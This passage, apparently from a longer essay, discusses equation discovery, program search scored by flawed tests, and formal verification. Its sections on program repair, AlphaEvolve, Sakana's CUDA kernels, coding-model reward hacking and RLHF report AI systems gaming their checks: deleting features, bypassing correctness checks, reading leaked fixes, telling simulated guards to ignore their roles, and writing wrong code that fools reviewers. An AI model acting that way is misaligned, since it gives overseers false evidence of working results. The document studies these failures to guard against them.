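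A newer benchmark called LLM-SRBench has 239 problems that are harder to answer from memory. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how its designers made them. For some problems, they took a known law and solved it for a different variable. The stopping law would become

v = √(49 + 14d) − 7

which gives a car's speed from the distance it took to stop. For the other problems, they combined known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones.

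The benchmark also checks whether a program has found the right form of equation. A language model replaces the constants with blanks and judges whether any values would make the proposed equation equivalent to the true one. No values of a and b turn a·v^b into v + v²/14, so the rival equation for stopping distance would get no credit on this measure, however well it fitted the data.

Recent programs fit these problems increasingly well. InsightSR's accuracy ranged from 41% in physics to 92% in materials science. *L2G-SR* (October 2026) reports the best numerical fit so far in all five groups of problems, using two small language models.

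Finding the right form of an equation is much harder than fitting the data. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports success rates below 10% for the methods it compared. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the rates ranged from 0% to 29%, depending on the program and the field. In the results that L2G-SR collects, a search method called LLM-SR fitted 44% of the materials problems to within 1% with one language model and 60% with another. When Wang and colleagues ran LLM-SR with a third model, it recovered the right form for only 4% of them.

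The language models in these three studies had between 4 and 27 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the leading models could do.

Recall isn't necessarily a fault outside a benchmark. A language model trained on physics textbooks might propose a·v + b·v² for stopping distances because physicists worked it out long ago, and their work would be a better reason to believe the equation than a good fit. But a reader can't tell from the equation whether its form came from the data or from a textbook. A search could also settle on a well-known law where it doesn't apply, and the reader might accept it because it looks familiar.

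### Short is not the same as understood

Researchers often call an equation interpretable because it is short. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue that this confuses sparsity (having few terms) with understanding the mechanism. They found that few papers on equation discovery define "interpretable", and that most use it to mean sparse. Some use it to mean that a reader can easily see how the equation behaves over a wide range of inputs, and a few use it to mean that the terms correspond to known physical mechanisms. Rowan and Doostan think that understanding the mechanism is what matters in the physical sciences, and that sparsity is sometimes no advantage.

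The stopping formulas support them. The rival formula has fewer symbols than the law but is harder to repair. An engineer can correct the reaction time in the law by changing one number. The rival mixes reaction and braking in both of its constants, so she would have to collect new data and refit the formula.

An extreme example comes from Desmond's work on inflation, a burst of expansion that most cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. The exhaustive search looked for a formula for the energy that drove it, as a function of a quantity φ. The best-scoring formula had only six symbols by Desmond's count:

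exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ))))

The equation fits the data, but Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particle physics. De Franca and colleagues explain more generally why length is a poor guide to how easy an expression is to understand. The chain of functions f(g(h(x))) has four symbols and f(x) + h(x)·g(x) has eight, but the longer expression can be easier to think about.

Desmond tried to fix the problem by changing the score to favour formulas that resembled published theories of inflation, rather than short ones. The top-scoring formulas then looked more reasonable, including θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²). But resembling earlier theories is only a rough substitute for having a mechanism, and a score like this makes new ideas harder to find.

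Rowan and Doostan accept a similar drawback. They doubt that a discovery can be both novel and interpretable if an equation is interpretable only when people can connect it to a mechanism they understand. This standard may be too strict for science, because a short equation without a mechanism can still be a good starting point. Kepler fitted his laws of planetary motion to astronomical measurements, and Newton explained them later. But for someone who has to rely on an equation in new conditions, the mechanism matters more than the equation's length. Makke and Chawla note that both men's work fitted the data well, but Newton's could also predict what would happen where there was no data.

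### Can the justification come later?

Kepler's example suggests a reply to most of the worries in this section. Philosophers of science have long separated discovery from justification. An idea can come from a guess, a dream or a machine, as long as independent evidence later supports it. Desmond mentions Planck's formula for the light that hot objects give off, which began as a fit to measurements and was later explained by quantum mechanics. An opaque search does no harm if its result can be justified in this way.

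The reply works well in mathematics, where people can directly check a result such as the record set of 512 points. They can't check a formula about cars or galaxies this way, so whether the reply works there depends largely on what counts as independent evidence.

More data from the same range of speeds would add little, because the rival and the law differ by at most 1.3 metres between 5 and 20 metres per second. With a scatter of 4 metres, it would take about 40 stops at the speed where they differ most to get even moderate evidence against the rival, and about 170 if the rival had the better constants. At 40 metres per second the gap is 24 metres, so a single stop would probably be enough. Garmaev and colleagues judge their own equations this way, treating a low error outside the training range as a practical sign that they have found the true law. *RISR* (2026), another recent language-model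 method, also reports accuracy separately inside and outside the training range.

The new data must also play no part in choosing the formula. If people use the high-speed stops to choose among formulas, those stops become part of the search. If 1,000 wrong formulas each have a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, about ten will pass, so a pass is weak evidence for a formula unless people know how many were tested.

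Theory can also provide independent support, especially if people can measure its parts separately. An engineer can time drivers' reactions in a simulator, measure braking on a test track, and check the results against the constants in the stopping law. No measurement of a driver or a car corresponds to 1.42. An explanation invented after seeing the formula is much weaker support, because people can find a reason for almost anything, as the data scientist did when accepting the spike in income at age 38.

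Some fields can't meet these conditions. Cosmologists have many theories of inflation, but Desmond counts only three measured numbers to test them. With so little evidence, a preference built into the score, for short formulas or for familiar ones, largely determines which theory looks best, so nobody can treat such a search as a harmless source of ideas.

Even when good tests are possible, people have to know which one to run. A stop at 40 metres per second is informative because two formulas that fit the data equally well predict different results for it. Someone who has only the winning formula doesn't know that the other one exists. Records of the search make a formula much easier to justify, even though the justification doesn't in principle depend on how the formula was discovered.

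### Which records of the search would help?

A complete log would be useless to most people, since nobody is going to read 22 million formulas. A few pages could hold most of what an overseer needs:

| Record | Use in the stopping example |
|---|---|
| Source and range of the data | Flag any prediction above 20 m/s, and ask whether the roads were dry |
| Symbols or terms the search could use | See whether it could have found a term for rain |
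| Best alternatives, with their scores | Find the speeds at which they disagree |
| Winner under different charges for length | See whether the choice depends on the 0.25 |
| Fitting method, and results of refitting the discarded forms | Check that the search didn't drop a good form by accident |
| Number of formulas tried, and the data used to choose among them | Judge how likely a wrong formula was to pass by luck |
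| Language model and prompt, if any | Ask whether the form is a known law |

The list of alternatives is probably the most valuable of these. De Franca and colleagues recommend that programs return estimates of uncertainty and several formulas of similar accuracy, so that users can decide which formula is most likely to hold outside the data. When many models are good, Rudin looks for one that people can read. An overseer can use the alternatives to find where the data don't settle the answer.

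Choosing the alternatives takes some care, because the top twenty formulas on a list may be small variations of one formula, and their agreement would then mean nothing. A program could look for formulas that fit the data about equally well but whose predictions differ as much as possible elsewhere. If an overseer received the law and its rival, with a note that their predictions differ by 24 metres at 40 metres per second, they could test a car at that speed on a track to see which is more accurate.

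## What happens when programs are chosen by a flawed test?

A search for programs usually runs each candidate on a set of tests and counts how many it passes. This can go wrong because several programs can pass every test, just as several formulas can fit the same recorded stops.

Suppose someone wants a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. She writes three tests: [2, 1] should become [1, 2], and both [3, 1, 2] and [1, 3, 2] should become [1, 2, 3]. The search can use counting, loops, comparisons and swaps, but has no ready-made sorting command. At least three programs get full marks:

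| Program | Her three tests | Result for [40, 7] | Result for [3, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from 1 up to the length of the list | All passed | [1, 2], wrong | [1, 2, 3] |
| Sweep through the list once, swapping neighbours that are out of order | All passed | [7, 40] | [2, 1, 3], wrong |
| Repeat the sweep until nothing changes | All passed | [7, 40] | [1, 2, 3] |

The first program ignores the numbers in the list. It passes because every test happens to contain the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and it is the shortest of the three, so a search that penalizes length would choose it. The person who wrote the tests meant them to represent all lists, but the search uses only the scores.

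The flaw in the first program is obvious to anyone who reads it, but the flaw in the second takes more thought to see. One sweep from left to right moves a small number at most one place to the left, so a 1 at the end of a long list stays near the end.

More tests would eliminate both wrong programs, but they can't make up for a bad check. If the tester only checked that the output was in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass every test she could write.

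### Patches that deleted the problem

Both faults appeared in automatic program repair, an early use of program search on real software. A typical repair system started with a program that failed at least one test, tried many changes to the code, and kept a change, called a patch, if the program then passed all its tests. GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that their system, which used genetic search to find patches, had fixed 55 of 105 defects in programs such as PHP, Python and Wireshark.

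Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems. They reran the original tests, then analysed each patch that passed to see whether it really fixed the defect.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
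| Patches re-examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that gave the right output on the original tests | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of those, patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects correctly fixed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Nearly three-quarters of GenProg's patches were accepted despite producing wrong output on the tests used to select them, because many of the tests didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and the system ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore crash the test script, and the system would count some of these crashes as passes.

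Most of the patches that did pass deleted the code that the failing test used. Often only one test covered a feature, so a patch could pass by deleting the feature. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to do ordinary decompression. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff instead of correcting it, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

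To test how much the elaborate searches had contributed, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It correctly fixed three defects, as many as the best of the other systems. For the two defects that GenProg had correctly fixed, the right repair was to delete code.

Better tests did not help GenProg find more correct patches. The team corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran the search again. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained very few correct patches. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's. Better tests can reject more wrong programs, but they can't help a search find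 a correct program outside its search space.

Outsiders took about three years to publish these findings, and they could do so only because GenProg's developers had released the patches and the testing software. Qi and colleagues also wanted to study PAR, another well-known system, but could not get its patches despite repeated requests.

Developers had already read some of GenProg's patches in an earlier study, where they answered maintenance questions about patched code. The study concluded that they could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that the study does not indicate whether any of the developers thought the patches were wrong. A deletion is easy to maintain even if it doesn't fix the bug, and nobody had asked the developers whether it did.

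Other systems had the same problem. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that, for many systems of the time, most of the accepted patches failed tests that had not been used to select them. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers responded mainly by generating extra tests, and later by training models to predict from a patch's code whether it was correct.

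### Loopholes in mathematical scores

In newer systems, such as AlphaEvolve from the first section, a language model writes the candidate programs. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.

The team also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the team, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that it was "extremely good at locating" such exploits.

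Some of the flaws came from approximations. When a problem requires a function that is never negative, a simple checker tests a grid of points, because a computer can't check every point. The function x(x − 1) is zero or positive at every whole number but equals −0.25 at x = ½, so a checker that tested only whole numbers would accept it.

The researchers usually responded by changing the score. In one problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner was equally far from four others. A program could come close to this by squeezing some corners together, so they divided each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which made the score worse when corners were squeezed.

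A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows the effect of testing on too few inputs. The task is to place as few rectangles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3. The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for every n, but they scored programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all the perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of these programs on every size, its results were inconsistent for sizes that weren't perfect squares.

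In another experiment, a flawed score ranked a correct program below a cheat. AlphaEvolve searched for a program that would question guards in a logic puzzle and then open one of three doors, the best of which hid $110. It found a strategy that guaranteed the $110 if the guards followed the rules, but small language models played the guards and made so many mistakes that the strategy earned only $83 on average. The search then found a program that told the guards to ignore their roles and tell the truth, and that program earned the full $110.

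Judged by its score alone, the program seemed to have solved the puzzle perfectly. The researchers could tell otherwise just by reading its questions and the notes in which the language model had proposed attacking the simulation rather than playing by its rules. They found the tiling program's weakness, by contrast, when they ran it on new sizes.

They found these problems during their own experiments, and as mathematicians they knew what a real solution should look like. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which describes another project that used AlphaEvolve, lists the design of scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as one of the jobs left to people.

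### Fast code that skipped the work

The company Sakana AI learned that its score was flawed after announcing its results. In February 2025 it introduced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do a graphics chip's calculations. The score measured the speed of kernels that gave the right answer, and the company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks.

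Robert Lange and his co-workers at Sakana had released the best kernels and a dataset of all the others with their report. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the check for correct answers. Other people tested the kernels and could not reproduce the reported speeds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement, issued by 24 February, in which the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". Reading the kernels and rerunning them had both revealed the fault within weeks, whereas it took three years with GenProg.

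A kernel can pass a test like this without calculating anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that pass because the checker reads the answer from memory where an earlier calculation left it. Such a kernel appears correct and extremely fast in the results, but a programmer who reads its code can see that it is empty.

Sakana's researchers later measured how much of their apparent progress came from faults like these. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing problems. The average kernel was 3.13 times as fast as the original code, but only 1.49 times as fast when they left out the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the false speedups were between 50-fold and 120-fold. The remaining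 gain of about half is still valuable, so the search had produced real improvements as well as false ones.

The team built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and the starting conditions. They also had language models read each kernel before testing it, each checking for one of three kinds of error. On sets where half the kernels were correct, the models judged between 73% and 82% of them correctly. This is well above chance and saves testing time, but if a search produced thousands of bad kernels, many would get past the models.

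### Coding models and their tests

AI developers now train many coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, so a flawed test can affect the model as well as the program it writes. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it reward hacking when a model learns an unintended solution that earns a high reward. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports that reward hacking was "prevalent". The model sometimes copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel, and the researchers had to add strict rules to stop it.

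Finished products also game their tests. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did so explicitly on *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for test exploitation. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found unusually high rates of such behaviour on research engineering tasks, especially from OpenAI's o3 model.

The software company Poolside discovered a case of benchmark hacking because of a suspicious score. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training rose 20% over one weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Its score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The staff were suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump. They found that the test environments still contained the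 history of changes to each project's code, which can include the fix that the model is supposed to write.

A second test, which the model had not trained on, revealed the fault. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study of three leading models, uses the same method. The models repeatedly tried to improve kernels and other algorithms using one set of tasks, while the researchers held back a more realistic set. If a program's score rises on the first set but not on the second, the improvement isn't real. This comparison also works for a neural predictor, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the program.

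### When people are the test

A company could replace the tests with people who read each program and approve or reject it. Their approval is then the score, and it can also be flawed.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how training models to win approval affects human judgement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training language models on people's ratings. Ten students with Python experience judged programs written for 250 competition-style problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

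Human ratings were too expensive to use in training, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of about 34 tests for its problem. They chose two because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), and better than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

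After training, the share of the model's programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. The share that people misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the change. Nine of the ten people made more mistakes than before.

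The incorrect programs also became less readable, with more complicated structure and fewer of the small named functions that programmers use to divide up their code. Although the model was trained to please readers, its reward depended only on passing the kind of test that readers tend to run, not on writing clear code.

For comparison, the team trained a model on the full set of tests. It became more accurate, and its wrong programs misled people much less often. The flawed reward therefore caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

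Only ten people judged the programs in this study, and the model had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The training reward was a pair of tests that imitated reviewers' habits, so the experiment is less direct evidence about the effect of real ratings. A parallel experiment on reading comprehension used two reward models trained on human judgements. The share of wrong answers that its 35 evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

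### Training for answers that are easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried rewarding clarity directly in training, using written solutions to grade-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes.

They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The score rewarded answers that were in fact correct, so it was not flawed in the usual sense, but it did not reward readability.

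The team then set up a game between two models. The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover writes solutions in either a helpful role, where it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, where it is rewarded for wrong solutions that do. After each round, a new verifier trains on examples from all the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so it learns from wrong solutions that convinced earlier verifiers.

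Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as legible as the original model's solutions and correct much more often. They were still less accurate than solutions from the model trained only on answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The sneaky solutions also improved. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting errors in them as training went on, although the researchers warn that the pilot may have been flawed. If the trend is real, the same training that makes honest work easier to check can also make a model better at writing convincing mistakes when it is rewarded for doing so.

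One of the two conditions the method depends on is that the researchers knew the right answer to every training problem. When they rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, not for being correct, it could fool the smaller verifiers from the early rounds, and more than 80% of its answers were then wrong. Verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool.

The other condition is a suitable gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

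These were short maths solutions written by models from the GPT-4 family, so the results may not carry over to large programs or to today's models. Still, together with Wen and colleagues' results, they suggest that rewarding readability is safest when the reward also includes a separate, reliable measure of correctness, though people depend most on reading the output when they have no such measure.

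### Will readers still catch the faults?

The programs in these cases were all written in ordinary programming languages, which did nothing to prevent the failures. GenProg's weak tests would have selected bad neural networks just as readily as bad patches. People could find many of the faults by running the programs again, on the same tests or new ones, without reading the code.

Still, as with the asthma rule, reading the code helped people decide what to test next. When Qi and colleagues saw that a patch had deleted a feature, they knew to write a test that used it, and they produced a failing test for every wrong patch they analysed. Publishing the code mattered as much as making it readable, because people outside the GenProg and Sakana teams found the faults in those teams' patches and kernels.

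But the faults in these cases were fairly easy to spot by reading, because hiding them did not raise a program's score. A reader could see that a kernel was empty, and the notes on the logic puzzle described the cheat in plain English. If a reader's approval becomes part of the score, the search will favour programs whose faults that reader overlooks.

Suppose 1,000 programs pass a weak set of tests, but only 100 of them are right. A reviewer approves all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which Wen and colleagues' students approved wrong programs before the training. She approves 370 programs, 270 of them wrong. Asking her to read them again won't help much, because she doesn't notice these faults. A second reviewer with the same error rate, but who tends to miss unrelated faults, would approve only 81 of the 270. If the search creates new programs from the ones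 the first reviewer approved, they will inherit the faults she missed, so she will probably approve more than 30% of the wrong programs in the next batch.

As a precaution, a developer could have auditors read a sample of programs and never use their verdicts as a reward. As discussed in the last section, data can test a formula fairly only if they were not used to choose it, and the same applies to readers' opinions of a program. The Twitter user's opinion of Sakana's kernels was informative partly because the search had never optimised for it.

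This protection weakens over time if developers act on what the auditors find. Once someone reports a loophole, developers will want to close it, and the next search then runs against a test the auditors helped write. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has seen this with KernelBench, where new exploits appear after each round of fixes and are often harder to detect than the old ones.

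## Can machine checking and proof replace reading?

Tests try only some of the inputs a program might receive, so developers who close one loophole in a set of tests often find another. A proof can cover every input. If a computer could prove that a program never does anything harmful, nobody would need to read the program. Whether a computer can do this depends on the kind of model and on whether someone has written down the right property to prove.

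### Checking a tree and checking a network

Suppose a car with a top speed of 28 metres per second uses a small decision tree to decide when to brake. At speeds up to 14 metres per second, it brakes if the gap ahead is less than 28 metres. At higher speeds, it brakes if the gap is less than 40 metres. Engineers want to prove that the car always brakes when the gap is shorter than its stopping distance, v + v²/14 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second.

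| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Action | Worst case | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 | Under 28 | Brake | – | Yes |
| Up to 14 | 28 or more | Carry on | Speed 14, gap 28, needs 28 | Yes |
| 14 to 28 | Under 40 | Brake | – | Yes |
| 14 to 28 | 40 or more | Carry on | Speed 28, gap 40, needs 84 | No |

Each row is one leaf of the tree. Stopping distance grows with speed, so the worst case for a leaf that lets the car carry on is the highest speed with the smallest gap. Four checks therefore cover every possible speed and gap, and they reveal a fault in the last row. If the engineers change the 40 to 84, the same checks prove the property.

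In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this idea to find the smallest change to an input that would alter a tree's answer. Their method works out which inputs lead to each leaf, then measures the distance from the original input to the nearest leaf with a different answer. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, in which case the unit is on. Otherwise it outputs zero and is off. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

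A network with two units is small enough to check by hand:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each of the two units is either on or off, so a checker can prove that y is never negative by going through four cases. If only the first unit is on, x is positive and y = x. If only the second is on, x is negative and y = −x. Both are off only when x is 0, which makes y = 0, and they can never both be on. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a checker has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

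Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is always fast on such problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. This result describes the worst case, though, and Katz and colleagues also built a checker that often did much better. They tried it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Together, the networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights.

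One property concerned the networks' score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The checker proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It needed about 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, because settling about a tenth of the units often determined the rest.

Network verification has improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that this year's contest allowed 116 seconds for each of the aircraft properties, some of which had originally taken days. The contest also included an image network with 138 million parameters, but entrants only had to determine whether small changes to the pixels of particular images could change its answer. The contest's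 vision transformers, which are related in design to language models, had just two or three layers.

Guarantees about a small neural network can therefore be as firm as those about a decision tree, but proving them takes far more computation, and the amount can rise steeply as the network grows.

### Some questions are hard for readable models too

People who oversee a model also ask why it made a particular decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for a computer. They compared neural networks with linear models and with tree-like diagrams, a family that includes ordinary decision trees. For a refused loan, the questions might be:

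| Question | Tree-like diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would get the loan approved? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts alone guarantee a refusal? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants who share these facts would get a loan? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

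"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The coNP-complete problems are about as hard as the NP-complete ones, and computer scientists believe the other two classes are harder.

In every row, the network's entry is the hardest or tied for the hardest. But finding the shortest sufficient reason for a refusal is hard even for a decision tree. The path that an applicant follows through the tree always gives a sufficient reason, since it lists every fact that the tree used. Some of those facts may be unnecessary, though, and finding the shortest reason can mean searching through a huge number of combinations. Exact counting is hard for linear models, although a computer can approximate the count quickly for a linear model and probably can't for a network.

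Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have defined interpretability, and their results describe how difficulty grows in the worst case. Any of these questions is trivial for a tree with seven leaves. But the results do show that "Which model is easier to explain?" has no single answer, even when a computer produces the explanations.

Combining many trees removes most of the advantage. In a model with 200 trees of four leaves each, an input lands in one leaf of every tree, which allows up to 4²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰. Checking such models is NP-complete, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) notes that this is true even if each tree has only one split. Chen and colleagues got useful answers by computing a cautious estimate. For a 200-tree model that recognises handwritten digits, their method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for an exact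 method.

Designers can also make models easier to check by restricting their structure. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* describes a class of tree models that limits how similar the trees may be, so that a computer can check them in polynomial time. The same approach works for some neural networks, and one set of problems in the 2026 competition uses networks with a special two-level structure for which fast checking methods exist.

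At the other extreme, no general method can exist for checking programs in ordinary programming languages. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program will ever print a negative number. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints −1. The new program prints a negative number only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

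Models are therefore easier to check when they are written in a restricted language, and not all symbolic models are. A small tree is easy to check because it can't do very much. Chaudhuri similarly writes that formal methods tend to be efficient only for programs that are small or that divide into parts a computer can check separately.

People can still prove things about particular programs despite Rice's theorem. The theorem means that no tool can do so automatically in every case, so the programmer often has to supply part of the argument.

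### A proof about the wrong property

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program is meant to find the highest number in a list:

```
method Highest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> m >= a[i]
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> m >= a[i]
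  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" and "ensures" lines are the specification. If the list isn't empty, the result m must be at least as large as every number in it. The second "invariant" line is the programmer's hint about why the loop works: m is always at least as large as the first k numbers.

The verifier checks that the hint is true before the loop starts, when the program has read only one number. It then checks that if the hint is true before a pass through the loop, the hint is still true afterwards. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the hint is then the same as the specification. This argument works for a list of any length.

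Suppose the line inside the loop sets m to a[k] + 1 instead of a[k]. For the list [5, 3, 7] the program returns 8, which isn't in the list. The verifier still accepts the program, because 8 is at least as large as every number in the list. The user wanted the result to come from the list, but the specification left that out. Adding the line "ensures m in a" would make the verifier reject the faulty program.

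The property for the braking tree has a similar gap, since a car that always braked would satisfy it. Whoever writes a specification has to think of the useless or harmful programs that would meet it, and people often misjudge what a specification permits, as they did in the capture-the-flag experiments.

A specification can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. It could in 35 of the networks, but this turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that was already turning might continue to turn. The proof attempt was useful because it exposed a mistake in the engineers' expectations, but only someone who understood the aircraft could tell that the networks weren't at fault.

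### Gaps outside the specification

Even a good specification applies to a mathematical description of the world, which can be wrong. The proof for the corrected braking tree relies on a formula for dry roads, so a verified car could still hit something on a wet road.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that learns a model of a warehouse, mostly from driving along the main corridor. The robot then considers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut has no forklifts and is therefore safe, and a proof based on the model would reach the same conclusion. Delgrange suggests that the verifier should treat parts of the model based on little data as uncertified.

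A proof about a network may also not hold when the network runs on a real computer, because many verifiers treat its arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers. Near a boundary, the rounding can change the answer. In earlier competitions, one verifier could prove a property while another produced a counterexample that counted only because the rules allowed a small tolerance. The organisers tightened the rules this year, but they say some borderline cases still depend on the machine.

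The remaining problem is whether the checking tools themselves can be trusted. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The overall winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an unfinished tool had 955. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they may miss a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, even though its creator had an AI write the code.

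Lean deals with this problem by separating finding a proof from checking it. Any program, however complicated or unreliable, may propose a proof, but a small program called the kernel has to accept every step. Slides from Lean (2026) list several kernels written by different people in different languages. To pass, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every kernel that checked it. Ladner and colleagues would like neural network verifiers to eventually produce proofs that others can check in the same way.

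All of these gaps have caused faults in real software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that let groups of computers share data reliably, all of which experts had proved correct. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about things like the network or the file system. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. In one case the prover crashed and the tool recorded the crash as a successful verification.

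The team searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked. Later developers also learned from this result to concentrate their tests on the boundaries. The team built a toolkit for testing them that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### AI-written code with proofs

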